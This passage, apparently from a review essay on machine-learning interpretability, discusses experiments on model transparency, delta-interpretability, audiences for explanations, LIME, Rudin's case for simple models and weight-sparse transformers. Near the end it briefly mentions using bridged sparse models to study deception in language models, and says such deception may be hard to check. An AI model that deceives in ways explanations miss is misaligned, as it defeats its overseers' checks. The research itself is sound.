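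In Lage and colleagues' experiments, these changes affected speed much more than accuracy. None had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed and the practice test had removed people who struggled. But people got more counterfactual questions wrong than simulation questions, and in most of the experiments they took longest over the counterfactual ones.

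The aliens made the experiments cleaner but less like real use. Doctors recognised the danger in the asthma rule because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics, but the experimenters had deliberately made such knowledge useless. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledged that people ultimately care about tasks that draw on outside knowledge, such as noticing that a system is about to make a mistake.

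Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this directly in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. For each model, some participants saw the weights and others saw a black box. Another group had no model. The researchers chose apartments and rounded the predictions so that the two models gave the same prices for all but one unusual apartment.

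In the first experiment, 1,250 people each priced twelve apartments. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict (forward simulation), then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. People who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. Yet in Lipton's terms the eight-feature model with visible weights is more transparent than the black box, and a patient person with a calculator could simulate it exactly.

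Being able to predict the model did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was on average more accurate than the people who adjusted its answers.

The last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, was meant to test whether people would catch a bad prediction. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the weights were less likely to correct this inflated price than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to resemble those elsewhere in the United States, gave much the same results.

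The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout, and two later experiments gave this some support. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. The researchers also measured weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simplest visible model and the eight-feature black box.

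In the fourth experiment, 800 people priced apartments either with or without a warning that a layout was unusual. Without the warning, those who saw the weights again did worse. With it, the researchers found no significant difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't. This suggests people had failed to notice the extra bathrooms, but it doesn't establish why. The weights may have overloaded them, as the researchers thought, or made them less attentive.

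The experiments covered one kind of model, one subject and lay participants, so they do not show that doctors would respond the same way. The participants had a reason to overrule the two-feature model, since they could see all eight facts about each apartment. In the 2021 version, the researchers compare this to the "broken leg problem", in which a model that predicts people's weekly cinema visits very well is no use for somebody who has just broken a leg.

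The visible weights did help the researchers, who explained that they could invent the awkward apartments because they could see how much the model valued bathrooms, and that this would have been harder with a black box. Caruana's team had also used a readable model to look for faults before anybody relied on it. The participants, however, had to use theirs while deciding one case after another. These results fit well with Doshi-Velez and Kim's guess that understanding a whole model and judging a single case call for different explanations.

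### Definitions and tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim agreed with Lipton that researchers were using "interpretability" without a shared meaning. Lipton asked each author to choose a definition and show that the model met it. Doshi-Velez and Kim started with a definition broad enough for everybody and asked for experiments to make it specific. Lipton's approach has trouble with terms such as "reasonable time", because even after an author defines the term, only an experiment can show whether a model meets it. The apartment studies tested simulatability experimentally by measuring how far people's guesses were from the model's predictions.

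Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues went further than either paper by describing interpretability as a latent property, which researchers cannot observe directly but can infer from people's behaviour. Designers influence it through things such as the number of features, and it affects what people can do with the model. On this account, users' behaviour rather than modellers' intuition should decide what is interpretable.

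Their results make it hard to treat interpretability as a single property. Seeing the internals of a two-feature model made people better at predicting its output but worse at catching its mistake. Anyone who wants to rank that model against a black box must first say which ability matters, as Lipton wanted authors to do. An experimenter who reports only a simulation score makes that choice without stating it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal fits these results better than the idea of a single latent property does, because their matrix could have several dimensions and they expected different tasks to need different methods. Who the users are also matters, but that is a separate dispute.

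### What happened to the matrix

Nobody seems to have built the matrix. The experiments with aliens and apartments would not fill any of its entries, since Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted results from real applications. Four years after their paper, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, drew a diagram with methods at the top, uses at the bottom, and a cloud between them to represent the lack of well-established links.

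Chen and colleagues suggested a more modest aim, which was to treat each method as a diagnostic instrument, like an X-ray machine that can reveal a broken bone but not a patient's overall health. They sorted existing methods into eight groups by the question they help answer, such as which features mattered to a prediction or what small change would reverse it. Researchers and users would then establish links between methods and uses one at a time. Doshi-Velez and Kim had hoped to discover the important categories by factorising a large body of results, whereas Chen and colleagues drew up categories first and expected later studies to correct them.

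Doshi-Velez and Kim's procedure begins by narrowing the problem. In their hypothetical example, a data scientist wants to debug a model that recognises objects in photographs. "Debugging" is too vague to test, so the data scientist asks whether the model detects tennis rackets by looking for the people who hold them, checks that ordinary diagnostic tools cannot answer that question, and then picks methods that might.

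The team next tests whether each method does what its designers say, for example whether the parts of the image it marks as important really affect the prediction. Chen and colleagues complained that researchers often stop there and treat the result as evidence of usefulness. To test usefulness, the team trains some models on photographs in which rackets and people appear together and others on photographs without that pattern. It then checks which explanations reveal the difference, first with an automatic score and then with data scientists who do not know which model is which.

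The automatic score is a useful addition to Doshi-Velez and Kim's three kinds of evaluation. Like a functionally-grounded test, it involves no people, but it measures success on a version of the real task rather than a general property such as sparsity. It can only test for faults that somebody has thought of. A team could plant the racket problem because they already suspected it, but the pneumonia researchers could not have planted the asthma pattern before they saw it in the rules.

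## Interpretable to whom, and for whose benefit?

Doshi-Velez and Kim expected doctors and loan officers to need different explanations, but they still defined interpretability by what "a human" can understand. Other workshop papers defined it as a relation between a model and a particular person. Under that definition, anyone who calls a model interpretable must say to whom, which naturally raises the question of who benefits from the explanation.

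### A definition with a number in it

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues gave the most exact version in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017). Inspired by the theory of computation, which classifies a language by how powerful a machine must be to recognise it, they rated a procedure's interpretability by what it does for a chosen target model. The target may be a person, a linear model, a decision tree or something with superhuman abilities.

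Suppose the target's expected error on some task is e, and e′ after it receives information from the procedure. The procedure is δ-interpretable for that target if e′ ≤ δ × e. If the error falls from 0.20 to 0.15, δ is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. A smaller δ is better, and a procedure that leaves the error unchanged has a δ of 1. Researchers can give some cases more weight than others, so the same definition covers a whole model or the region around a single input.

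The target has to remain the same kind of model. A linear model can take new weights or better features, but it cannot use the fact that two features matter only in combination, because it has no term for combinations.

Two of their examples show the range of the definition. In the first, the target was a linear model that predicted people's medical costs from 32 groups of diagnoses, with an average error of 103.64% of the average cost. Adding 19 more detailed diagnosis categories cut the error to 95.83%, so δ was 0.925. In the second, the target was an engineer at a semiconductor plant. Using a list of at most four rules that an algorithm had learned from production data, he found and fixed a problem with the gas flows. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the failures fell from 20% to 19% and δ was 0.95.

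The first example fits poorly with the rule about the target, because a linear model with 19 more variables is a larger model. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018) conceded this in *TIP*, a longer version of the paper, but replied that experts would still find the model readable. Whether the definition applies then depends on an expert's opinion of what is readable, the kind of judgement the definition was supposed to avoid.

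### Understanding or usefulness

The complex model in the medical example used 264 diagnosis categories and had an error of 96.52%, so the simple model was slightly more accurate than the one it was supposedly learning from. The definition permits this because the procedure doesn't need access to a complex model at all, and may be an "oracle" that comes up with useful information. A narrower version of the definition requires the information to come from a complex model, but not to describe that model.

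This makes the test too easy to pass when the target is a person. Nobody can specify what kind of model a person is, so the rule that the target must remain the same kind of model excludes very little. A black box that prints accurate house prices reduces the errors of anyone who copies them, so it counts as interpretable.

The test can also miss real understanding. Suppose the doctors in the pneumonia project had discovered that the neural network rated asthmatics as low-risk. They would have learned something important about the network, but they would not have judged patients any better, because they already knew that asthmatics needed urgent care. For that task, δ would be 1. An experimenter could measure the gain in understanding only by choosing another task, such as deciding whether to use the network.

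Dhurandhar and colleagues tied interpretability to performance because people who ask for an interpretation want one that bears on the task at hand. Without that requirement, they argued, anything could count as an explanation of anything else. They also argued that even people who just want to understand a concept must test themselves on a relevant task to be sure that they do. The longer version of their paper compares the procedure to a teacher, the target to a student and the observer to the student's parent. The parent may have no way of asking whether the lesson made sense, so the parent tests the student before and after it. If the student gets worse, δ is above 1, and they call the teacher "interpretable but bad".

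This is a good argument for treating performance as evidence of understanding. It doesn't show that understanding consists in better performance, since a student can also improve by memorising the answers. And if a teacher can be interpretable but bad, then a teacher can convey information that isn't useful, and δ measures only usefulness.

One of their own experiments illustrates this. They used five networks of different sizes to help train a much smaller one to recognise handwritten digits. The most accurate, with about 1.2 million parameters, had a δ of 0.98, while one with about 50,000 parameters had a better δ of 0.95. The most accurate network was almost certain of its answer on nearly 98% of the images, and since it passed on only its degree of certainty, the small network learned almost nothing new. The result ranks the networks by how well they train a smaller one using this method,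 but does not show which a person would find easier to understand.

*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) uses the term δ-interpretable differently: one system is δ-interpretable by another on a given input if their outputs differ by less than δ. This definition does take the complex model into account, but it measures agreement. A simple model that copied the network's mistake about asthmatics would score well, while a doctor who understood the mistake and gave a higher risk estimate would score badly.

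### Audiences and beneficiaries

At the same workshop, Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, approached the matter through people's reasons for wanting to see into a system. He listed eight types of transparency, each of which may need its own kind of explanation and its own test of success:

1. Developers learn how their system works, so that they can debug or improve it.
2. Users get a sense of what the system is doing, so that they can predict its behaviour in new circumstances and come to trust it.
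3. Society learns the system's strengths and limits and gets over a reasonable fear of the unknown.
4. A user learns why the system made one decision, such as refusing credit, and can check or challenge it.
5. An expert, perhaps a regulator, traces a decision in detail, for example after a self-driving car crashes.
6. Testers monitor the system against safety standards.
7. A user feels comfortable with a decision and keeps using the system.
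8. A user does something the deployer wants, such as buying a product that Amazon recommends.

Weller distinguished the audience for an explanation from its beneficiary. In the last two types, the user is the audience, but the deployer, which owns and releases the system, benefits. He thought the first six types were broadly good for society, provided the explanations were faithful.

Weller illustrated how the seventh type could go wrong with an experiment in which researchers asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, reported that 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason and 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information. Weller worried that deployers might soothe their users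 with equally empty explanations.

The experiment supports him less than these figures suggest. They cover only the 46 of 120 participants who were asked a small favour, meaning that the researcher had fewer pages to copy than they did. When the favour was big, 24% agreed without a reason, 24% with the empty reason and 42% with the real one. Weller left these results out. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) adds that groups of 15 or 16 people are too small to support firm conclusions, and that a partial replication in 1985 failed to reproduce the effect. Langer and colleagues thought that people start to weigh a reason once agreeing takes some effort. Someone who has been refused a loan has a lot at stake, so empty explanations may be a bigger danger in shopping recommendations than in credit decisions.

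The formal definition does not guard against empty explanations. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested that when a person takes no action on an explanation, the quantity to improve might be the person's satisfaction or confidence. In the photocopier experiment, six of the 15 people given no reason refused the small favour, compared with one of the 15 given the empty reason and one of the 16 given the real one. If a deployer counted each refusal as an error, δ (the error rate with a reason divided by the rate without one) would be 0.17 for the empty reason and 0.16 for the real one.

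Weller's own safeguard was faithfulness. He called an explanation faithful if it accurately conveys a true understanding without hiding important details, and compared this to telling the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. He admitted that this definition was hard to make precise and called finding practical tests for it an open problem. Later researchers gave the word narrower meanings.

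Weller illustrated the difficulty with a classifier that labels a photograph "beagle" and a second program that cuts out the part of the picture responsible. The cut-out should include the dog's legs only if the classifier used them, which is what the cut-out was meant to reveal. Asking people which parts of a beagle matter doesn't help, because the classifier may rely on something else. He mentioned a system that may have told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. He suggested working on one context at a time. He also noted that a more faithful explanation may take more time and effort to understand, which may make it useless to a hurried audience.

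Faithfulness might not be enough either. In discussing the eighth type, Weller warned that a deployer could choose, from many faithful explanations, the one that served its own interests. A bank might truthfully attribute a refusal to the applicant's debts without mentioning that the applicant's postcode also counted. That explanation would not be faithful, however, if faithfulness required the whole truth.

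Near the end of the paper, Weller suggested measuring explanations by how much they improve the recipient's performance, which is close to δ-interpretability. He liked that this avoids measuring what goes on in the recipient's mind. His example was advising a beginner at chess to control the centre. The advice would help, but it leaves out much of how a strong player chooses a move. An explanation can therefore do well on this measure without being faithful.

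Even faithful information given to everybody can harm the people it is meant to help. Weller borrowed an example in which six cars cross a road network by two routes, three on each, and every journey takes 83 units of time. The drivers then learn of a link road between the routes. Each picks the quickest way, which congests the busiest stretches, and every journey takes 92 units.

### Six roles around one loan

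*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts people into six roles by their relation to a system. One of its scenarios is a loan application, like the earlier example of the lender whose model rejects anyone with debts above 40% of income and the applicant whose $15,000 debt is over that limit.

The creators own or build the model. To improve it, they need both explanations of its outputs and a view of its workings. The operators are the employees who deal with customers. They enter the data and receive the result, so they need to know that they have entered the right data, for instance whether the $15,000 should include a mortgage. The executors make the decision, so they need to know whether the 40% limit leads to good lending. Here they are the senior employees who decided how the lender would act on the model's output, since the operators only pass the decision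 on.

The applicant is the decision-subject, who wants to know why the lender refused and what to do about it. The data-subjects are past borrowers and others whose records trained the model. They never see its outputs, so explanations of those outputs are no use to them, but they may want to know whether deleting their records would change anything. With a neural network, deletion would change nothing until the lender retrained the model. The financial regulator and the ombudsman are examiners. If they investigate a complaint, they need the explanation that the system gave, or would have given, at the time.

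Tomsett and colleagues defined interpretability as the extent to which an agent obtains and can use the information a system provides, and described this as compatible with δ-interpretability. Under this definition, the lender's model has a separate degree of interpretability for each of these people. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), by an IBM team that included Dhurandhar and Varshney, matches methods to people in much the same way. It proposes showing a loan officer similar applicants who had been successful, showing a rejected applicant which changes might reverse the decision, and giving a bank executive a simpler model that approximates the whole system.

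The roles are sometimes hard to assign, and Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the doctor or the patient was the executor in a medical scenario. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), Suresh, Gomez and colleagues objected that roles conflate what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient may both make decisions with the model's help yet need very different explanations. An auditor may want the same detail as a developer but know less about machine learning, and almost everyone wants to know whether a model is biased. Suresh and colleagues proposed describing people's knowledge separately from their goals, and counting personal experience as knowledge. On this view, two rejected applicants with the same role could still need different explanations.

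### When audiences want incompatible things

Relative definitions settle some arguments. A model can be interpretable to its developers but not to the people it is used to judge, and nobody has to decide whether linear models are more interpretable than neural networks in general. Researchers still often leave the audience unstated, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) urges them to name it and the decisions their work is meant to support. In mechanistic interpretability, the audience has mostly been specialists. *PatchLens* (2026) says that the field's tools assume technical expertise, and that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output comes from studies of other methods.

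But a relative definition gives no way to choose between audiences. Suppose the lender publishes its 40% limit, and applicants' error in predicting whether they will get a loan falls from 30% to 6%, a δ of 0.2. Some applicants also learn to move debts where the lender cannot see them, and the lender's error in predicting who will repay rises from 0.20 to 0.24, a δ of 1.2. The published rule is interpretable to the applicants, but it makes the lender worse off.

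Averaging the two numbers gives 0.7, which is better than the 1 that both sides would get if the lender published nothing. Taking the larger gives 1.2, which favours publishing nothing. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested taking the largest δ for a model that has to work on several sets of data. Using that method for several groups of people would give the lender a veto over publication.

Privacy causes a similar conflict. Similar past cases may be the best explanation for a loan officer, but showing them to the applicant could expose other customers' finances. Tomsett and colleagues suggested that owners could use the roles to decide who sees what, and to plan for conflicts between them. This is realistic, but it leaves the choice to the party Weller had identified as benefiting from the most suspect explanations. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) widens the relation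 to include the social and technical systems around the information and its audience. That takes the lender's power into account, but someone still has to decide whether the applicant's interest in knowing the limit outweighs the lender's interest in hiding it.

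## Should the model be simple, or is a separate explanation enough?

If a loan officer, an applicant and a bank executive each need a different explanation, the lender can use a model simple enough for all three to read, or keep a complicated model and produce a separate explanation for each person. Lipton treated transparency and post-hoc explanation as two senses of "interpretability", but many people at the workshops saw them as rival recommendations about what to build.

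### The case for a separate explanation

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, a position paper for the first WHI, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for explaining a model only from its inputs and outputs. They called this approach model-agnostic because it works on any kind of model.

Their main reason was accuracy. They thought no short set of rules, decision tree or additive model could reliably tell whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, because the vocabulary is too large and words change one another's meaning. Images and audio raise the same difficulty. People can understand only models of limited complexity, so anyone who insists on understanding the whole model must accept a less accurate one for these tasks.

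Ribeiro and colleagues also give reasons for separate explanations that apply even where a simple model would do. A rule list offers only rules as an explanation, and its designer has to fix its length in advance, but users differ in how many rules they can handle. The paper mentions one case in which 41 rules were too many and another in which somebody patiently analysed 29,050. A separate explanation can also use words when the model works on numbers that mean nothing to people. Staff can keep the kind of explanation they already know when their company replaces its model, and engineers can compare two very different models in the same terms.

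They admitted that the approach has limits. Some laws or ethical rules may require exact explanations, which could make a black box unacceptable. Simple models may also be better when they are just as accurate, or when interpretability matters much more than accuracy. Explanations of single predictions may seem to contradict one another, because a flexible model can use the same feature differently in different cases.

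### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had already introduced a model-agnostic method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near any one input. Suppose a model rates the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. LIME explains the rating in five steps:

1. It describes the input in terms that people understand, here as a list of the words present. For a photograph, it uses patches of similar pixels.
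2. It makes many variants by randomly deleting words, or by greying out patches.
3. It runs the model on each variant and records the output.
4. It gives each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. It fits a small linear model to the recorded outputs, so that errors on close variants count for more.

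The general objective is to find the explanation g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the black box and π weights each variant by closeness. L is the weighted sum of squared differences between f and g over all the variants, and Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues ruled out explanations with more than a set number of words.

In an invented example, LIME may delete only "not" and "bad", and each deletion halves a variant's weight.

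| Variant | Black box's probability of "positive" | Weight | Explanation's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is not bad | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| This is not | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| This is bad | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| This is | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The linear model with the smallest weighted error starts at 0.1, adds 0.5 if "not" is present and adds 0.2 if "bad" is present. A reader could easily conclude that the model being explained treats "bad" as mildly favourable, although it gives "This is bad" a probability of only 0.1. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained a neural network's rating of the original sentence, both words likewise received positive weights, because the sentence was positive only when it contained both. They acknowledged that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is very irregular even close to the input, and suggested estimating how well the explanation fits and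 telling the user.

They also tested whether LIME helps people find faults in models. One model distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared almost entirely in the atheism posts. Its accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages collected separately. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). People with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better model from the explanations, even though the worse one had scored higher on the original test.

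In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

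### How local is "local"?

LIME's explanation of the same black box depends on how quickly a variant's weight falls with its distance from the original sentence. If all four variants counted equally, the weight for "bad" would drop from 0.2 to 0.05, and a user would probably ignore it. If each deletion divided a variant's weight by ten, "bad" would get about 0.42.

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, a paper for the third WHI, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argued that adjusting this setting isn't enough. For numerical data, LIME draws its variants from across the whole dataset and then gives the nearby ones more weight. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 points that formed two crescents. The border between the two classes curved, so the line for a local explanation should have sloped differently in different places. But LIME's lines for three widely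 separated points had similar slopes, because they followed the overall shape of the border instead of the nearby part. As a result, features that matter across the whole dataset hid features that matter only locally.

They measured this by checking how well an explanation agreed with the model inside a small sphere around the input. On data about credit-card defaults, LIME averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Tuning the weights to be more local raised this only to 0.70. Their own method searches outwards from the input for the nearest point that the model classifies differently, then samples only around that point. It reached 0.85, and it also scored highest on the other four datasets.

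This method is more accurate near the input, but because it samples around the border, it describes what separates a rejected applicant from the nearest approval, whereas LIME describes how the model behaves around the applicant. The test also depends on the chosen distance, and LIME did much better in larger spheres. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) rejects the idea of one right level of locality. It proposes letting users explore different levels, and treats coverage, or how widely an explanation applies, as worth reporting.

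Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had already moved in this direction in *Nothing Else Matters*, which replaced the linear model with if-then rules. They judged explanations by how often people think they can predict the model's output, how often their predictions are right, and how much effort predicting takes. For the example sentence, a rule could be that the model predicts "positive" when "not" and "bad" occur together. This describes the combination correctly and makes it clearer when the explanation applies.

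Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compared methods like LIME to scientific models. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, and an engineer who knows this can use it safely. Similarly, an expert who knows where an approximation breaks down can use it to explore a model, but the people affected by a decision usually don't know the approximation's limits. The three concluded that most explanation methods were, at best, "locally reliable but globally misleading".

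They also pointed out that a method can't simply delete a pixel or a salary to measure its effect. It has to substitute another value, and the choice affects the result. If a method replaces parts of an image with grey, the parts that were already grey appear not to matter. If it blurs the image instead, the classifier appears to ignore colour.

Mittelstadt and colleagues preferred to tell people what change in their data would have changed the decision. The rejected loan applicant would learn that the loan would have been approved with a debt of $12,000. Such a statement can be exactly true of the lender's model, but it helps only if it concerns something the applicant cares about.

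### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, an invited speaker at the 2018 workshop, thinks people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions if they can avoid it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes her best-known argument, which starts from the point that an explanation of a black box is usually a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. But an explanation that matches the black box only 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users can't tell which cases those are.

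Ribeiro and colleagues had accepted much of this. They wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, but they thought it only needed to match the model's behavior near the input being explained. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people can rely on a partial explanation.

Rudin's argument is strong against explanations that imitate the model, but it doesn't apply to every true statement about a model. The statement that a debt of $12,000 would have been low enough is true of the lender's model but doesn't imitate it. Rudin instead objected to such statements because the smallest change that reverses a decision may vary from person to person, and because they don't help a decision-maker who must consider facts outside the database.

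She also warned that a model can imitate another's predictions closely while using different features. In American data, criminal history is correlated with race, so an explanation might attribute a prediction of arrest to the person being black, even if the model never uses race. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted its own linear model, which depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that this method could not show that COMPAS used race, though she doesn't claim to know that it didn't.

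Her alternative was to search directly for an accurate simple model. One algorithm, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises the share of cases it gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is justified only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Like LIME's objective, this adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of error, but LIME measures error against the black box's outputs near one input, while CORELS measures it against what happened to the people in the data. The rule list makes the decisions itself, so there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe the model.

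### Does simplicity cost accuracy?

Many researchers assumed that simple models must be less accurate. Rudin called this a myth and gave several kinds of evidence against it.

One comparison was between COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information, and three rules that CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two models made similar numbers of each kind of error. The rules are also less prone to data-entry errors because they need fewer entries. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms contain at least one.

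This comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy by using a secret model, but it is weak evidence about complex models. Rudin herself noted that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if its owner published it.

A 2018 FICO competition is better evidence. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the data, and an additive model she had helped build won one of the prizes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretability improved accuracy more, because reading the models made it possible to notice and correct problems in the data.

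Rudin also had a theoretical reason to expect such results. Many different models often fit a limited dataset about equally well. She calls these the Rashomon set and argues that a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. She presented this as a theory to test, and a simple model may be hard to find even if one exists. Caruana's additive model eventually matched the neural network on the pneumonia data, which supports her argument. But the logistic regression that the project originally chose performed much worse than the network on one dataset.

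Rudin acknowledged that interpretable models can take more computing, expertise and analysts' time, but thought the extra effort was justified when mistakes are serious. She suggested that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. Either rule would make developers of black boxes look for an interpretable model before claiming that none would work.

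Her claim of equal accuracy is mainly about tabular data with meaningful features. For photographs, she described a neural network that identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of the bird with parts of birds in its training images and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks she and her colleagues had adapted. A person can check which parts it matched and how much each match counted, but much of the computation behind those matches is still opaque, because the network learned its measure of similarity.

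### Who needs the explanation?

The two sides were often thinking of different people. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote about customers wondering why a website had recommended a book and engineers choosing between models, while Rudin wrote about prisoners and patients. She did not object to using black boxes during research, for example to find out how much accuracy was possible.

They disagree more directly about finding faults. Rudin argued that a black box with an explanation leaves people with two models to troubleshoot instead of one. But LIME helped the students notice the snow, and Rudin conceded that an explained black box would also have revealed that a network was using the word "portable" on X-rays, which identified the type of machine.

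Rudin's argument is much stronger for decisions about individuals than for debugging. An approximate explanation can be useful for debugging because a fault usually affects many cases, and an engineer who suspects one can test for it. A prisoner has only one case, and the explanation may be wrong about it.

Simple models don't solve every problem for decision-makers either. Rudin pointed out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that a judge could see this if the model were transparent. But in the apartment-price experiments, people who saw a model's weights were less likely to correct its mistake about the bathrooms. Judges might need both access to the model and a warning about what it leaves out.

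### Language models built to be transparent

Understanding sentences was Ribeiro and colleagues' main example of a task beyond simple models. Researchers have since tried to make language models more transparent by changing how they train them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, with most of the weights forced to zero. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly all the weights are in use, so each neuron connects to a great many others. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was not zero.

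Most of their models had eight layers and could read 256 tokens at a time. They trained the models on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code written by other language models, then tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it when they replaced everything else with its average activation. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

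The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Later, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark. When the researchers removed only the nodes in their circuits, the models did much worse on the tasks.

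Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit computes how deeply Python lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a convincing diagram, because the researchers predicted the failure from the mechanism.

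In Lipton's terms, these weight-sparse models are partly decomposable, but nobody could simulate a whole one by hand. Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Some nodes in the more complicated circuits still had several functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones could be explained on their own, far more than in dense models.

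Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a given total size, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. So far, Rudin's claim that a simple model need not be less accurate does not extend to language models.

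Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They suggest training bridged models to study narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

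A bridged model is much more detailed than a LIME explanation, and researchers can test it by intervening on both it and the model it imitates. But it is still separate from the model in use, so Rudin's objection applies. Its users would have to find where the imitation fails, and the cases that matter most, such as deception, may be the hardest to check.

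## Can an explanation convince people and still be false to the model?

Rudin's objection to separate explanations matters most when nobody can tell that the explanation is wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that NLP researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Weller had also required a faithful explanation to leave out nothing important.

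An explanation can convince people without being faithful to the model, or be faithful without convincing them. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a picture highlighting the wolf's face would have looked right but been false. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the worst outcome is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning.

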